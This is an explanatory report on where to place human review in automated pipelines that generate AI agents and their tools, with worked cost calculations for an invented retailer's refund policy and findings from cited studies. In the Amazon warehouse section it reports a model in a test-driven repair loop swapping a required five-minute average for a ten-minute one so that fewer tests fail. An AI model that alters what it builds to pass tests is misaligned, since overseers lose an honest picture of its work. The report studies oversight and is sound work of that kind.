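# Where to place human review in automated agent-building pipelines

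## How agents are built automatically, and where a person can check the work

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools, which are single-purpose programs that do things like look up an order or issue a payment. Engineers first built agents by hand, reading the organisation's procedure, choosing the tools, writing the code and testing the result. Software now does much of this work. An agent-building pipeline is an automated sequence that turns a written procedure or request into a working agent or the tools it uses.

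Companies already sell such pipelines. Sierra's *Ghostwriter* builds an agent from material that customer-service teams upload, such as call transcripts, recorded interviews with experts or standard operating procedures (SOPs, which are written step-by-step instructions for staff). In the product announcement, *Agents as a service*, Sierra promises that customers no longer need to write integrations or create test simulations by hand. Instead, they state what they want, then review and approve the result before it goes live. Other firms build pipelines for their own use. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (Kujanpää, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Amazon that compiles a warehouse procedure into tools.

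A single approval at the end is hard to do well, because errors in the finished agent may come from any earlier stage. Morris (2026) points out in *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops* that agents generate code faster than people can inspect it, so a person who insists on seeing every line becomes the bottleneck. But each stage of a pipeline hands an artefact to the next, such as a table or a set of test results, and the organisation can place a review point at any of these handovers. There, the work either waits for a person to review it or a person checks a sample.

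This report uses one example throughout, and all its details and numbers are invented. A retailer has a refund policy of 40 rules. Under one rule, customers have 30 days to return goods; under another, refunds above $500 go to a manager. A pipeline turns the policy into a mapping with one row per rule, then uses the mapping to generate 12 tools, which total 3,000 lines of code. The expert is the head of the refunds desk, who knows the policy better than anyone but has little time and does not read code.

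### The stages and their artefacts

The full sequence has eight stages, although real pipelines merge or skip some of them.

| Stage | Artefact | Who can read it | Errors that can first arise here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source procedure | SOP or policy text | Business expert | Outdated or contradictory rules; gaps that staff fill from experience |
| Specification | Statement of what the agent must do, with exceptions and success criteria | Business expert, compliance officer | A lost exception; a wrong guess at an ambiguous rule |
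| Mapping | Table linking each rule to a tool, argument or field | Business expert together with an engineer | The right rule tied to the wrong field |
| Generated code | Tools and the agent's instructions | Engineer | Faulty logic; missing access checks; exposed data |
| Tests | Cases, expected results, pass report | Business expert for the expected results, engineer for the rest | A wrong expected result; a case nobody thought of |
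| Shadow run | List of differences between the new agent and the current one | Business expert | A comparison that leaves out rare cases |
| Release | Version, settings, permissions | Engineer, compliance officer | Excess permissions; test settings in live use |
| Live action | Record of a run; approval request | Front-line staff, business expert | A bad choice on an unusual case; data or policy that has changed since release |

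The first errors come from the staff who write the procedures, because they write for colleagues who can fill in the gaps. A refund policy might allow 30 days without stating whether the count starts at order or at delivery, since everyone on the refunds desk knows. Only someone who does the work is likely to notice the omission, which is one reason to keep such people in charge of the text. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) describes a method in which every update to the standard operating procedure needs explicit review and approval.

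When the pipeline restates the policy as a specification, a model has to settle the question the policy left open, and it may wrongly choose 30 days from the order. The specification is still in plain language, so the head of refunds can catch the mistake in a minute if she gets to read the specification.

Suppose the specification correctly starts the count at delivery. The mapping must then link "delivery" to a field in the order system, which may have one field for the date a parcel left the warehouse and another for the date it arrived. Checking this row of the mapping takes both the head of refunds, who knows which date the rule needs, and an engineer, who knows which date each field holds. Together they need to read only a few words of the row.

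The other half of a mapping links each tool to the service behind it, and these links are usually simple. Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues (2025), in *From REST to MCP*, traced 968 tools that software vendors had published for agents back to the vendors' application programming interfaces (an API is the set of operations that one program offers to others). About 90% of the tools called exactly one operation. The rest combined several, so a reader needs to check them more carefully. One tool, for example, could assign, resolve, ignore or reopen security incidents, depending on an argument. If a row in the mapping names that tool but omits the argument, the reader can't see which action was chosen.

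Code is the first artefact that a business expert cannot review. *The hurdle was git, not the AI* (Vonk, 2026) retells an Anthropic customer story about ABC Legal, a company that delivers legal documents. Fifteen members of its steering committee, none of them software developers, each had a working agent within a week. But the chief technology officer had to explain to them what a pull request was (the step in which a colleague reviews a change before it joins the shared code). People can now build an agent without the skills needed to check its code, so an organisation that relies on pull requests for review leaves out many of the people who know what the agent should do.

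Engineers have the opposite difficulty, because they can see whether code runs but may not see whether the business needs it. In *VIVID*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built tools for a city tourism company with a three-step pipeline. A language model drafted a schema (the tool's description and arguments), then wrote the code, and any code that failed unit tests was sent back for repair. Each batch yielded 20 candidate tools, and a manual check found that about 75% matched a real business scenario. The repair loop could not fix the other quarter because it dealt only with whether an implementation was valid, and a tool that nobody needs can pass its unit tests. The team had developers verify business meaning, implementation and data exposure, and used the fully automatic version only as an exploration.

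The business expert can check the work again at the testing stage if the tests are written as concrete cases, such as a customer who returns headphones 31 days after delivery and should be refused. The expected result is the most important part to check. If the pipeline derives both the code and the expected results from the same misread specification, the two will agree and every test will pass. A shadow run, in which the new agent works on live inputs beside the current one without acting, adds real cases that nobody had to think up. But comparing the two agents' outputs won't reveal a mistake that both of them make.

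The agent gets real permissions at release, and some protections belong at that stage because they work regardless of what the model does. Salesforce's *Applied AI*, a guide to the company's own practice, gives an example similar to the one used here, in which an agent may draft a refund but only fixed code with a hard cap on the amount can issue it. A compliance officer can check this cap without understanding how the agent works.

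Finally, a person can check the work while the agent is running. In the tourism system, staff see which tool the agent has chosen and the arguments it has filled in. They can pick another tool, change a date range or stop the run. They have reason to check, since the agent got every step right on only 59% of 283 test queries. An earlier version handled 2,375 orders over three months of use, and fewer than 1% ended in error after staff had stepped in where needed. The two figures come from different versions doing different work, so the difference between them does not measure how many errors staff caught.

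### A pipeline at Cisco

Outshift, a unit of Cisco, has released an open-source pipeline that starts from an API description instead of a procedure. Its engineers tried it on Komodor, a platform for finding faults in Kubernetes, which runs programs across groups of servers. A single command turns Komodor's API description into a tool for every operation, the skeleton of an agent, and an evaluation suite.

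A person reviews the agent's work while building the test suite. They type a typical request, look at which tools the agent called, and approve the final answer. The approved cases form what Outshift calls a golden dataset, a record of expected behaviour. A second command then reruns every case, and a language model scores the answers for correctness and invented content. Outshift claims that the whole process cuts development from weeks to hours.

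An API description lists what a service can do, but not what the organisation wants done with it. This pipeline therefore has no counterpart to the refund policy, and people first judge whether the agent behaves correctly after the code exists. *ADR-004* (2025), a design decision record from CNOE (Cloud Native Operational Excellence), the forum that hosts the generator, adds an overlay, which is a separate file of improvements to the API description. A language model can write the overlay before code generation begins, so a person could review it at that stage. The original descriptions are often as vague as "Perform an operation on list", which gives an agent little help in choosing among tools. For Argo Workflows, a system for running multi-step computing jobs, the overlay held 511 changes covering 255 operations.

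Most of those changes are a sentence or two of plain English on when to use an operation, and an engineer who knows the service could review them. The code is harder to check. CNOE's *Architecture Overview* compares a 5,735-line function written the traditional way with 82 lines from the generator, but a reader who does not program could not check even the shorter version.

CNOE recommends that teams review the overlay for critical APIs, but its introduction to the project, *OpenAPI MCP Codegen*, also advertises "zero-touch maintenance", in which an automatic workflow updates the tools whenever the API changes. If the workflow rewrites an overlay after a team has reviewed it, nobody has read the version in use unless the update also waits for review.

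### Blocking, sampling and monitoring

A blocking check holds the work until a person approves it. For example, if the head of refunds must sign off all 40 mapping rows before the pipeline generates any code, her availability limits how fast the project can move. An approval request is a blocking check in live use, where an agent pauses until a person permits a particular action.

In a sampled check, the reviewer reads some of the items and the rest go ahead unread. What she learns depends on the sampling method. A random sample gives a fair picture of common errors but can easily miss a rare one. A sample of doubtful cases is only as good as the method used to identify them.

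Monitoring after the fact means reading records of what the agent has done. It cannot stop the first bad refund, but it can limit how many follow. It works well for actions the retailer can reverse but poorly for large payments.

Organisations move between these as their confidence grows. Salesforce describes three phases after release. People first review every output, then only those on which the agent signals low confidence, and finally a random sample of about 5%. The second phase is risky because reviewers don't see outputs that are wrong but on which the agent signals high confidence. Salesforce is also a vendor describing its own practice, so its schedule does not establish that 5% is enough for other organisations.

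How a reviewer corrects a defect matters as much as when she finds it. Morris distinguishes being "in the loop", where a person corrects the faulty artefact, from being "on the loop", where a person corrects whatever produced it. In the refund case, a reviewer in the loop would change the row that has the wrong date field, while a reviewer on the loop would change the instructions or field descriptions that led the pipeline to that field, so that the next run gets the row right. If the pipeline regularly regenerates its artefacts, it will soon overwrite a correction made only to the row.

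### Terms for judging a check

A check's detection rate is the share of existing defects that it finds. If a mapping has ten wrong rows and the reviewer finds seven, her detection rate is 70%. In ordinary work nobody knows the total, so an organisation can estimate the rate only by planting known errors or by counting the defects that turn up later. An escaped defect is one that gets past every check and into use.

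Fan-out is the number of later items that one earlier error spoils. Mastouri and colleagues came close to measuring it when they automatically generated tools from the descriptions of 77 APIs and ran a sample from each. Every sampled tool worked for 59 of the APIs. For 15 of the other 18, most or all of the sampled tools failed because of a fault in something they shared, such as a description that did not say how a program should prove its identity to the service. None of the 151 sampled tools for Stripe, the payments company, worked at first, but all of them did after the researchers repaired that one class of fault.

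Anyone running the tool would have noticed those failures, because the service rejected the request. A misread refund rule can spread just as widely without causing an error. If three tools all count the 30 days from the order date, all three will run normally and refuse refunds to customers who were entitled to them.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. A column of passed tests can lead to it. The Cisco evaluation mode may too, because the person judges an answer already on the screen without having to write down the right one first.

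The head of refunds could reread the 40 rules, read the specification, or go through the 40 rows with an engineer. She could also check test cases or watch a shadow run. She doesn't have time to do all of this, and somebody else would have to read the 3,000 lines of code. Which artefact should an expert with limited time review?

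## Working out what a check costs and what it catches

The head of refunds can compare her options by estimating what each review would save and subtracting what it would cost. For one review point, the calculation is:

> Value of a review point = the sum, over all defect types, of [number present × share surviving earlier checks × detection rate × (loss if it escapes − cost of fixing it here)] − cost of the review

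The number present is how many defects of one type the pipeline has introduced by that stage. For coding errors, it is zero when the reviewer reads the mapping, because no code exists yet. The share surviving earlier checks excludes defects already caught, so the detection rate applies only to the rest. Multiplying the three gives the number of defects the review finds, and the part in round brackets is the saving on each. The cost of the review is mostly staff time, which the retailer pays for even if the reviewer finds nothing.

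The loss is the hardest term to estimate. *A Model and Sensitivity Analysis of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) presents a similar calculation for conventional software. It splits the loss into the chance that the defect ever causes a failure in use, the cost of repairing it then, and the cost of the damage, such as compensation. An error in a rule about a product the retailer no longer sells may never cost anything. At the other extreme, *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) cites an analysis of nine large IBM products in which about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. A single average loss would hide such differences, so the calculation treats each type of defect separately.

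If a later check would catch some of the errors this one misses, the loss from a missed error is a weighted average of what it costs when caught later and what it costs when it escapes. Suppose an escaped mapping error costs $500, and a later code review would catch a fifth of such errors at $50 each. Missing one in the mapping then costs 0.8 × $500 + 0.2 × $50, or $410. An error with a high fan-out counts as one error with a large loss, because correcting one row prevents all the faulty tools it would have caused.

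### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the mapping has 5 wrong rows and the code has 5 errors of its own. The first five lines of the table are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy, and the last two are calculated from them.

| | Mapping review | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to read (assumed) | 40 rows | 3,000 lines |
| Speed (assumed) | 2 minutes a row | 300 lines an hour |
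| Mapping errors present (assumed), and share found (assumed) | 5, of which 70% | 5, of which 20% |
| Coding errors present (assumed), and share found (assumed) | None yet | 5, of which 50% |
| Cost of an hour of staff time (assumed) | $100 | $100 |
| Total time (calculated) | 80 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Defects found, and time for each (calculated) | 3.5, at 23 minutes | 3.5, at 171 minutes |

Half a defect is an average over many similar pipelines. Each review finds 3.5 defects if it is the only one, but the code review takes more than seven times as long.

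A code review done after the mapping review finds fewer defects. Only 1.5 mapping errors remain, and the engineer catches 20% of them, or 0.3. With the 2.5 coding errors she also catches, the total is 2.8 defects, at 214 minutes of review each. Her ten hours cost $1,000, so the code review pays for itself only if an escaped defect costs over about $357 more than fixing it at that stage. The mapping review costs $133 and pays for itself if that difference is more than about $38.

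Suppose the difference is $250 for every defect. The mapping review then gains the retailer about $742, while adding the code review loses $300. At $450, the gains are about $1,442 and $260. A wrong date field that leads the retailer to pay fifty $60 refunds it did not owe costs $3,000, far above either threshold. A clumsy sentence in a message to customers probably costs less than both. But the code review mostly finds coding errors, so the retailer should ask what those would cost. Catching a single error that could expose customer records might justify the ten hours.

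The 80 minutes cover one person's time, but a mapping often needs both a business expert and an engineer. If both do the whole review, the staff time doubles to 46 minutes per defect, which is still about a quarter of the figure for code. The detection rate is also uncertain. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews of software caught from 31% to 93% of defects. At 31%, one reviewer would find 1.55 defects in the mapping, at 52 minutes each.

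### Where the errors arise

The mapping review does so well partly because half of the errors are in the mapping. If there were 1 mapping error and 9 coding errors, with everything else unchanged, the mapping review would find 0.7 defects on average, at 114 minutes of reviewer time each. A code review on its own would find 4.7, at 128 minutes each, so the mapping review's advantage would nearly disappear. If the mapping review needed two people, it would take 229 minutes per defect, more than the code review.

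Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a general rule that explains the change. Their model separates errors that a stage inherits from errors that the stage adds, and a check on the incoming work can catch only the inherited ones. Paying for a stronger check is worthwhile only if its extra cost is no more than four quantities multiplied together:

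- the penalty for a bad item
- the chance that the item arrived with an error
- the chance that the stage would not have spoiled it anyway
- the improvement in the detection rate

When most errors arise after the check, the second and third quantities are small, and even a perfect check is worth little.

The model predicts that in a long chain where each stage spoils 5% of items and each check catches 70% of the errors passed on from earlier stages, the share of bad items settles at about 7%. Perfect checks would only reduce it to 5%, because each stage would still add new errors. Anand and Singh assume that errors and misses are independent, and they test the model against simulations built on the same assumptions. The model therefore supports the reasoning, but the retailer can't use it to find out how many errors its own pipeline makes.

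Published figures will not settle that either. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) describes empirical knowledge of which techniques find which types of defect as extremely limited. The retailer can collect its own figures by reviewing both artefacts in full for the first few pipelines and recording the stage at which each defect arose and the stage at which it was found. If nearly all the errors are in the code, the head of refunds should not spend much time on the mapping.

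### Defects that a reviewer finds but cannot fix

The calculation assumes that a defect will be corrected once it is found. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined cases where it might not be. They assembled 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately wrong, and compared two ways of choosing which 20% to review. One ranked the answers by how likely each was to be wrong. The other also accounted for how serious the error was and how easily a reviewer could correct it.

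Both methods left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed, which was close to the minimum possible with that much review capacity. But when the researchers counted only errors that the available evidence could repair, the first method left 88% of the wrong answers uncorrected and the second left 72%. The choice of queue can therefore matter, but the study doesn't establish how much it would matter in an office, because no people took part and fixed rules determined which errors counted as repairable.

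The second method also had drawbacks. It skipped every answer that overstated the scope of a claim, because such errors were hard to correct, and it left more of the serious errors in place. In the refund mapping, a wrong date field is easy to correct. A row that depends on an exception left unresolved in the policy is much harder to correct, but the retailer may need to hear about it more urgently. The head of refunds could count such a row as a useful find if she has the authority to get the policy changed.

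A check also needs to come at a point where the work can still be sent back for correction. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) ran 140 questions through a pipeline of agents and tracked 346 invented claims. Without any checks, 60.7% of the claims survived to the final report. An automatic check of the numbers at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while the same kind of check at every handover, with corrections passed on to the next agent, reduced it to 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to timing, but the check at the end could not trigger corrections, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of checking early from the benefit of being able to fix what the check finds.

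Checking every handover adds cost, even when software does the checking. *Sherlock* (2025) measured automatic checks that raised the cost of producing one output by up to 53 times, and a pipeline that repeats such checks adds their cost at each stage.

### Do late fixes cost far more?

Many software teams would put the review as early as possible without doing this arithmetic, because they believe that a defect becomes far more expensive to fix the longer it stays in the system. The belief comes largely from Barry Boehm, who published cost curves in 1976 and 1981 using data from large projects at companies such as IBM and Bell Labs. In the 1981 version, the cost of a fix on a large project rises about a hundredfold before the software reaches the customer. Boehm and Basili later softened the claim. They wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements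 and design, but that the factor is closer to 5 for small, non-critical systems.

Some of the evidence people cite is much weaker than Boehm's. Computer Things' *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021) discusses a popular chart attributed to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit searched for the underlying study and found that the institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme. Nobody has located any data behind the chart.

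Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, tested the belief on 171 software projects that ran between 2006 and 2014. Developers logged their work in minutes and recorded the phase in which each defect arose and the phase in which they removed it. The researchers divided the time spent in a removal phase by the number of defects removed, so their figures include the time needed to find a defect as well as to fix it. The medians were:

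| Where the defect arose | Removed early | Removed late |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 minutes (requirements review) | 33 minutes (integration test), 24 minutes (system test) |
| Design | 11 minutes (design review) | 13 minutes (system test), 14 minutes (acceptance test) |
| Code | 10 minutes (code review) | 13 minutes (system test), 16 minutes (acceptance test) |

None of the increases in the table was statistically significant, because times varied widely within each phase. The study's only significant increase was for defects from project planning, which took 8 minutes to remove in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. Even the slowest cases did not come near a hundredfold rise. The slowest 10% of requirements defects took more than 42 minutes each to remove in a requirements review and more than 126 minutes in system testing.

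The study has limits. All the teams used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work and then inspect each other's, and such teams may avoid the worst problems that surface late in a project. Half of the projects lasted about two months or less. The data also stop at delivery, so they exclude what a defect costs after customers encounter it.

Another dataset suggests a modest rise in fixing time. The Shape of Code's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021) plots 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and finds that the time to fix them grows roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and discovery, so a defect found four phases later takes about twice as long to fix as one found a phase later. It also notes that early detection takes effort of its own, since people may be unwilling to read a requirements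 document but happy to try out working software.

So the retailer should keep the cost of the repair separate from the cost of the damage, rather than multiply its late repair costs by 100. Changing a date field might take ten minutes in both March and June, but by June the agent may have refused refunds to hundreds of customers who were entitled to them. Those refusals belong in the loss term, and they can justify an early review even if the repair never becomes harder. In the worked example, the mapping review is the better choice simply because 40 rows take so little time to read.

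### When code is cheap to regenerate

In an agent-building pipeline, a late repair can take little work but still force someone to repeat a review. If an engineer discovers during code review that a mapping row names the wrong date, somebody corrects the row and the pipeline writes the code again. The engineer then has to review the new code.

The cost of rechecking depends on how much code changes. The 12 refund tools average 250 lines each. If the pipeline rewrites only one tool, rechecking it at 300 lines an hour takes 50 minutes and costs about $83. If three tools use the wrong date, rechecking them costs $250. If the pipeline regenerates everything, rereading it all costs another $1,000. Rechecking can therefore make late fixes expensive again, although the repair itself takes only a moment. The projects that Menzies and colleagues studied date from before language models wrote code,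 when a developer could usually correct a fault by changing only a few lines.

Regenerating a draft can also introduce new errors. If each full draft contains 5 coding errors on average, the engineer's work in finding 2.5 of them in the old draft may be wasted unless she added her corrections to the pipeline's instructions.

The retailer can avoid much of this by reviewing the mapping before generating any code. On the assumptions above, the two reviews together find 6.3 defects in either order. But if the code review comes first, the head of refunds will later find 2.8 mapping errors that require new code to fix, and the retailer may have to pay for the code review twice. It can reduce the repeated work by regenerating only the tools that depend on a changed row, or by showing the engineer which lines differ from the version she approved.

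In *Beyond Code Generation*, Bhati (2026) proposes tracking these costs with the Verification Tax, the ratio of the cost of testing, review, security checks and rework to the cost of generation. If the refund code costs $5 to generate and $1,000 to review, the review alone gives a ratio of 200. A cheaper model that generates the code for $1 would raise the ratio to 1,000 with no extra checking. A manager who treated the rise as a sign of waste could lower the ratio by skipping reviews, which is why Bhati warns against minimising it for its own sake. It is more useful to keep the acceptable number of escaped defects fixed and look for a cheaper way to reach it.

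*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that organisations have an incentive to release unverified work, because computing power keeps lowering the cost of automating a task while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce experts. If generating code became ten times cheaper, the retailer would still need ten hours of review, and the $357 threshold would not change.

### Checks that miss the same things

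Adding a second reviewer may help less than the detection rates suggest. Suppose a colleague rereads the 40 mapping rows after the head of refunds, and each of them would find 70% of the errors if working alone. The colleague can be expected to find 70% of the 1.5 errors that remain, or about 1.05, only if whether one person misses an error is unrelated to whether the other does.

Wagner handles the problem by giving every defect its own difficulty, the probability that a particular check misses it. Suppose half of the mapping errors are easy, so that each reader finds 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each finds 45%. Each reader still finds 70% on average. Both readers miss 0.25% of the easy errors (0.05 × 0.05) and about 30% of the hard ones (0.55 × 0.55), which is about 15% of all errors. Multiplying their average miss rates (0.3 × 0.3) gives only 9%, because it ignores that the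 errors left for the colleague are mostly ones that are hard for both.

Two readers catch more errors if the second is good at what the first finds difficult. The head of refunds might find 95% of the errors that require knowledge of the policy and 45% of those that require knowledge of the order system, while an engineer might have the reverse rates. If the two kinds of error are equally common, the pair misses under 3%. The table compares the value of a second 80-minute reading, again with invented numbers and 5 errors at the start.

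| How the two readers' misses relate | Share both miss | New errors the second reader finds | Minutes for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite strengths | 2.75% | 1.36 | 59 |
| Unrelated | 9% | 1.05 | 76 |
| Same strengths | 15.25% | 0.74 | 108 |
| Identical blind spots | 30% | 0 | No new errors |

Overlap matters less between the mapping review and the code review, because the code reviewer mostly finds a different type of defect. If the head of refunds has always caught the one mapping error she would catch, her review catches 2.5 more defects and needs to save $400 on each. If the head of refunds has always missed it, her review catches 3.5 more and needs to save about $286 on each. The earlier figure of $357 assumed that the two reviewers miss errors independently.

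Boehm and Basili raised the same concern about teams that combine several quality methods, asking "am I paying for the same defects to be removed three times?" They had evidence that peer review, analysis tools and testing catch different classes of defect, but not enough to recommend a particular mixture. They also report that reviewers who each read from an assigned perspective caught 35% more defects than undirected reviewers. In the refund case, one reader could follow a customer's return from delivery to payment while the other compares every field with the order system. AI reviewers may also share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, and Bhati lists how much their errors overlap as an open question.

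The retailer can test how often its own reviewers miss the same errors. It could put ten mistakes into a copy of the mapping, ask two people to read it separately, and compare their lists. If each finds seven and their misses are unrelated, they should both overlook about one of the ten. If they both overlook the same three, the second reading adds nothing, and the retailer should choose a second reader with different knowledge or spend the 80 minutes on another check.

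## Checking the procedure and specification before anything is generated

The head of refunds could first review the policy and the specification that the pipeline writes from it. She can read both without an engineer, but she has nothing to run yet, so she has to find the gaps by reading. She may not notice that some facts are missing because she has known them for so long.

### What the expert looks for

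For each rule, she can ask whether two careful people who had never worked on the refunds desk might read it and treat the same customer differently. Five kinds of gap can cause such a difference.

| Gap | Example from the refund policy | What she has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Missing threshold | Staff take extra care with large refunds | The amount that counts as large |
| Undefined term | Customers have 30 days to return goods | Whether the count starts at order or at delivery |
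| Boundary case | A customer posts a parcel on day 30 and it arrives on day 33 | Whether the return is in time |
| Exception | A fault appears on day 45 | Whether faulty goods are exempt from the 30-day limit |
| Conflicting rules | One rule excludes sale items, another covers all faulty items | Which rule applies to a faulty sale item |

Software can find some of the gaps in a procedure. In *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents*, from IBM Japan, a language model checks each procedure before generation for a clear trigger, complete inputs, unambiguous steps, a defined output and error-handling instructions. Wherever one is missing, it drafts a question for a person. The paper's sample procedure covers expenses under $250 and excludes those over $250, so it doesn't address an expense of exactly $250. A model can detect that gap, but someone with authority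 over the policy has to decide whether the procedure should cover a $250 expense.

The expert also writes success criteria for the finished agent, such as never refusing a customer who posts goods within 30 days of delivery. Finally, she writes a few worked cases with the right answers. For example, headphones that arrived on 1 March qualify for a refund if the customer posted them back on 31 March, but not if she posted them on 1 April. A pair of cases on either side of a limit clarifies it more reliably than more explanation would, and the pipeline can later use both cases as tests.

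Suppose she spends three minutes on each of the 40 rules. The review takes two hours and costs $200 at the rate assumed earlier. If she finds four gaps, the review pays for itself as long as leaving them in place would add an average of more than $50 per gap in costs.

### Amazon's warehouse alarms

The Amazon pipeline introduced earlier gives the most detailed evidence of how an incomplete procedure affects the tools built from it. Kujanpää and colleagues worked on alarms at a warehouse's outbound dock, where packages are sorted and loaded. When robots stall or error rates climb, an agent follows a written decision tree to find the cause and choose a response. The tree has 44 decision points, which the agent answers from data with true, false or "no data", and 19 actions, ranging from sending an alert to shutting down equipment or changing staffing.

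The pipeline builds one tool for each decision point before any alarm arrives. An agent first works through three past cases using the live data systems, and the pipeline saves a trace of the queries, the data returned and whether the answer was right. A language model writes the tool from the SOP text and the trace. The pipeline then runs the tool on labelled cases, and the model diagnoses any failures and rewrites the tool, for up to three rounds.

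The researchers tested each tool on a separate set of 100 to 200 cases and counted it as a success only if it got every case right. The last column below converts their percentages into numbers of tools.

| What the pipeline had to work with | Share of tools right on every held-out case | Failing tools out of 44 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| SOP text alone | 75.7% | 10.7 |
| SOP text and traces | 84.9% | 6.6 |
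| SOP text and test-driven repair | 89.3% | 4.7 |
| SOP text, traces and repair | 94.5% | 2.4 |
| The same, with labelled cases added for the rare situations (not deployed) | 96.6% | 1.5 |
| The same, with the ambiguous SOP text clarified as well (not deployed) | 99.9% | Under 0.1 |

The first four rows come from GLM-4.7, the open-weight model Amazon used to build its tools. The last two come from Claude Opus 4.6, which also reached 94.5% before the researchers improved the data and the text.

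Most of the improvement came without anyone rewriting the SOP. Much of what it left out was technical, such as field names, data types and how a system records missing values. The pipeline could find these details by querying the data, so an expert who spent review time supplying them would be doing work that software can do.

The repair step depended on subject-matter experts, though, who explained the logic of each decision point step by step. The researchers turned those explanations into a program, checked it with the experts, and used it to label about 16,000 historical cases. The experts had in effect supplied a second specification, more exact than the SOP. The 94.5% figure depends on it, so a company with only a written procedure shouldn't expect the same result.

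Four decision points caused almost all the remaining errors. In three of them, neither the SOP nor the labelled cases included rare data such as a negative denominator or an empty value. No test failed, so the repair step had nothing to correct.

The fourth had an ambiguous averaging window. Before sending staff away from an area, the agent must check that a conveyor belt is empty enough, using a five-minute average that ends at each sensor's latest reading. In Kujanpää and colleagues' example, the first draft of the tool was nearly right but left out readings exactly at the start of the window, and six tests failed. Two rounds later, the model had replaced the five-minute average with a ten-minute one. Fewer tests failed, so a reviewer who looked only at the number of passing tests would have preferred this version to the first draft, even though it no longer did what the SOP required.

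A failing tool typically got only one to three cases wrong out of about 200, so Amazon could still deploy the library. Whether the retailer could accept a similar error rate depends on which cases fail, because the one refund in a hundred that a tool mishandles might be the largest.

### How many worked cases to write

The Amazon pipeline reached 91.8% with only five labelled cases per decision point. A variant with no labels reached 91.6% by generating ten candidate tools and using their votes to choose the right answers. After the researchers clarified the SOP, a label-free version using a newer model reached 99.1%. These runs used different models, so comparisons between them are rough, but they suggest that a clear procedure can make up for a shortage of labelled cases.

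Every decision point had at least 100 labelled training cases, but at three decision points those cases lacked the unusual data that broke the tool. The head of refunds should therefore choose cases at the limits of the policy, such as a return on the last day or a refund of exactly $500. Fifty routine returns would take her longer to label and would probably reveal less.

### What Amazon's people still checked

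Amazon kept people involved after generation. Before promoting a new agent to production, Amazon runs it in shadow mode on live alarms, and people review the cases where it disagrees with the current agent. A new version of a tool also needs a manual review after it passes its tests. By the time of the paper, the tools had run on more than 5,000 production alarms and the team had not needed to withdraw a version.

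Kujanpää and colleagues regard clarifying an incomplete SOP as inherently human work, because an SOP records what its writer intended. Their results are consistent with this. A model can choose between a five-minute and a ten-minute average, but it cannot learn from the data which one the warehouse managers want.

The study covers a single application with a stable data system and a procedure already arranged as a decision tree. The researchers did not measure how long it took the experts to write their explanations or anyone to clarify the SOP, so it is unclear whether the improvement was worth the time. The same program also labeled both the training and held-out cases, so a tool built on a rule that the experts described wrongly would still count as a success.

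### Keeping the answers where the next version can use them

Once the head of refunds settles a question, someone has to record the answer where the pipeline will read it, because the next run overwrites a correction made only to the code. The IBM Japan paper calls this problem SOP-skill drift, where a skill is the set of instructions and code an agent follows to do a task.

The paper's remedy is to keep two documents. The SOP holds boundary rules, exceptions and business policies, while a separate file, which the paper calls contextual knowledge, holds technical details such as API addresses. The researchers tested this on eight workflows based on sample procedures from the jobs site Indeed. A model generated a skill from each procedure, and a developer corrected it. Software then identified what the developer had added, sorted the additions between the two documents, and generated the skill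 again without further human help. A language model judged whether the new skill was functionally equivalent to the developer's version, with three trials for each workflow.

The headline result is a rise in functional equivalence from 12% (about 3 of 24 trials) to 58% (about 14), but the two figures come from different ways of judging the skills. The judge made a naive comparison of the two versions for the 12% figure. For the 58% figure, it also received the contextual knowledge, so that it could accept differences this knowledge explained, and a report classifying the extracted items. Without the report, the rate fell to 29% (about 7 trials).

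The rate also depends on who judges. In an earlier evaluation of three workflows, people working with help from a language model rated 8 of 9 trials as equivalent. So the study does not establish how often a pipeline can rebuild a correct skill from the two documents. It offers better support for keeping the answers, because when the researchers revised the procedures in three ways, the knowledge they had already extracted covered 79.5% of the resulting gaps.

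Separating the documents also gives the expert less to read. In the earlier evaluation, the expense procedure grew from 21 lines to 72 once it included the missing rules and exceptions. With the technical details, the documentation ran to about 446 lines. A finance manager can review the 72 lines of business rules and leave the rest to an engineer.

### Which questions should reach a person

If a pipeline sends every unresolved question to the expert, she may spend her time on questions that a search could answer. Pandey, in *Why AI-Generated Code Is Easy but Engineering Trust Is Hard*, describes this problem at Salesforce, where a team used coding agents to build a mobile application designer. Before writing code, the agents had to write a specification listing assumptions, unresolved questions, success criteria and failure conditions. At first, nearly every unresolved question went to an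 engineer, including whether a component already existed and which command ran the tests.

The team then separated lookups from judgments. A lookup has an answer in the code, the documentation or the project history, and the agent must find it and cite the evidence. A judgment is a choice that no search can settle, such as what the product should do when a requirement is incomplete, and a person must make it. In the refund case, an agent can look up whether the order system stores a delivery date, but the head of refunds decides whether the retailer should refund a faulty sale item.

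On one feature, the only question that reached a person was what should happen when a user disconnects a field from its data source. The team decided that the system should clear the whole value. That decision contradicted an assumption elsewhere in the draft specification, so the workflow revised the success criteria and tests before implementation continued. A second piece of work needed no human answers.

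Pandey reports more than 4,500 passing tests for the first feature, but no comparison with ordinary development and no count of defects found later. Pandey also doesn't report whether anyone measured how often an agent looked up an answer to a question that needed the expert's judgment. That error would be hard to notice, because the expert never sees the question. She could guard against it by reading a sample of the questions that agents answered themselves.

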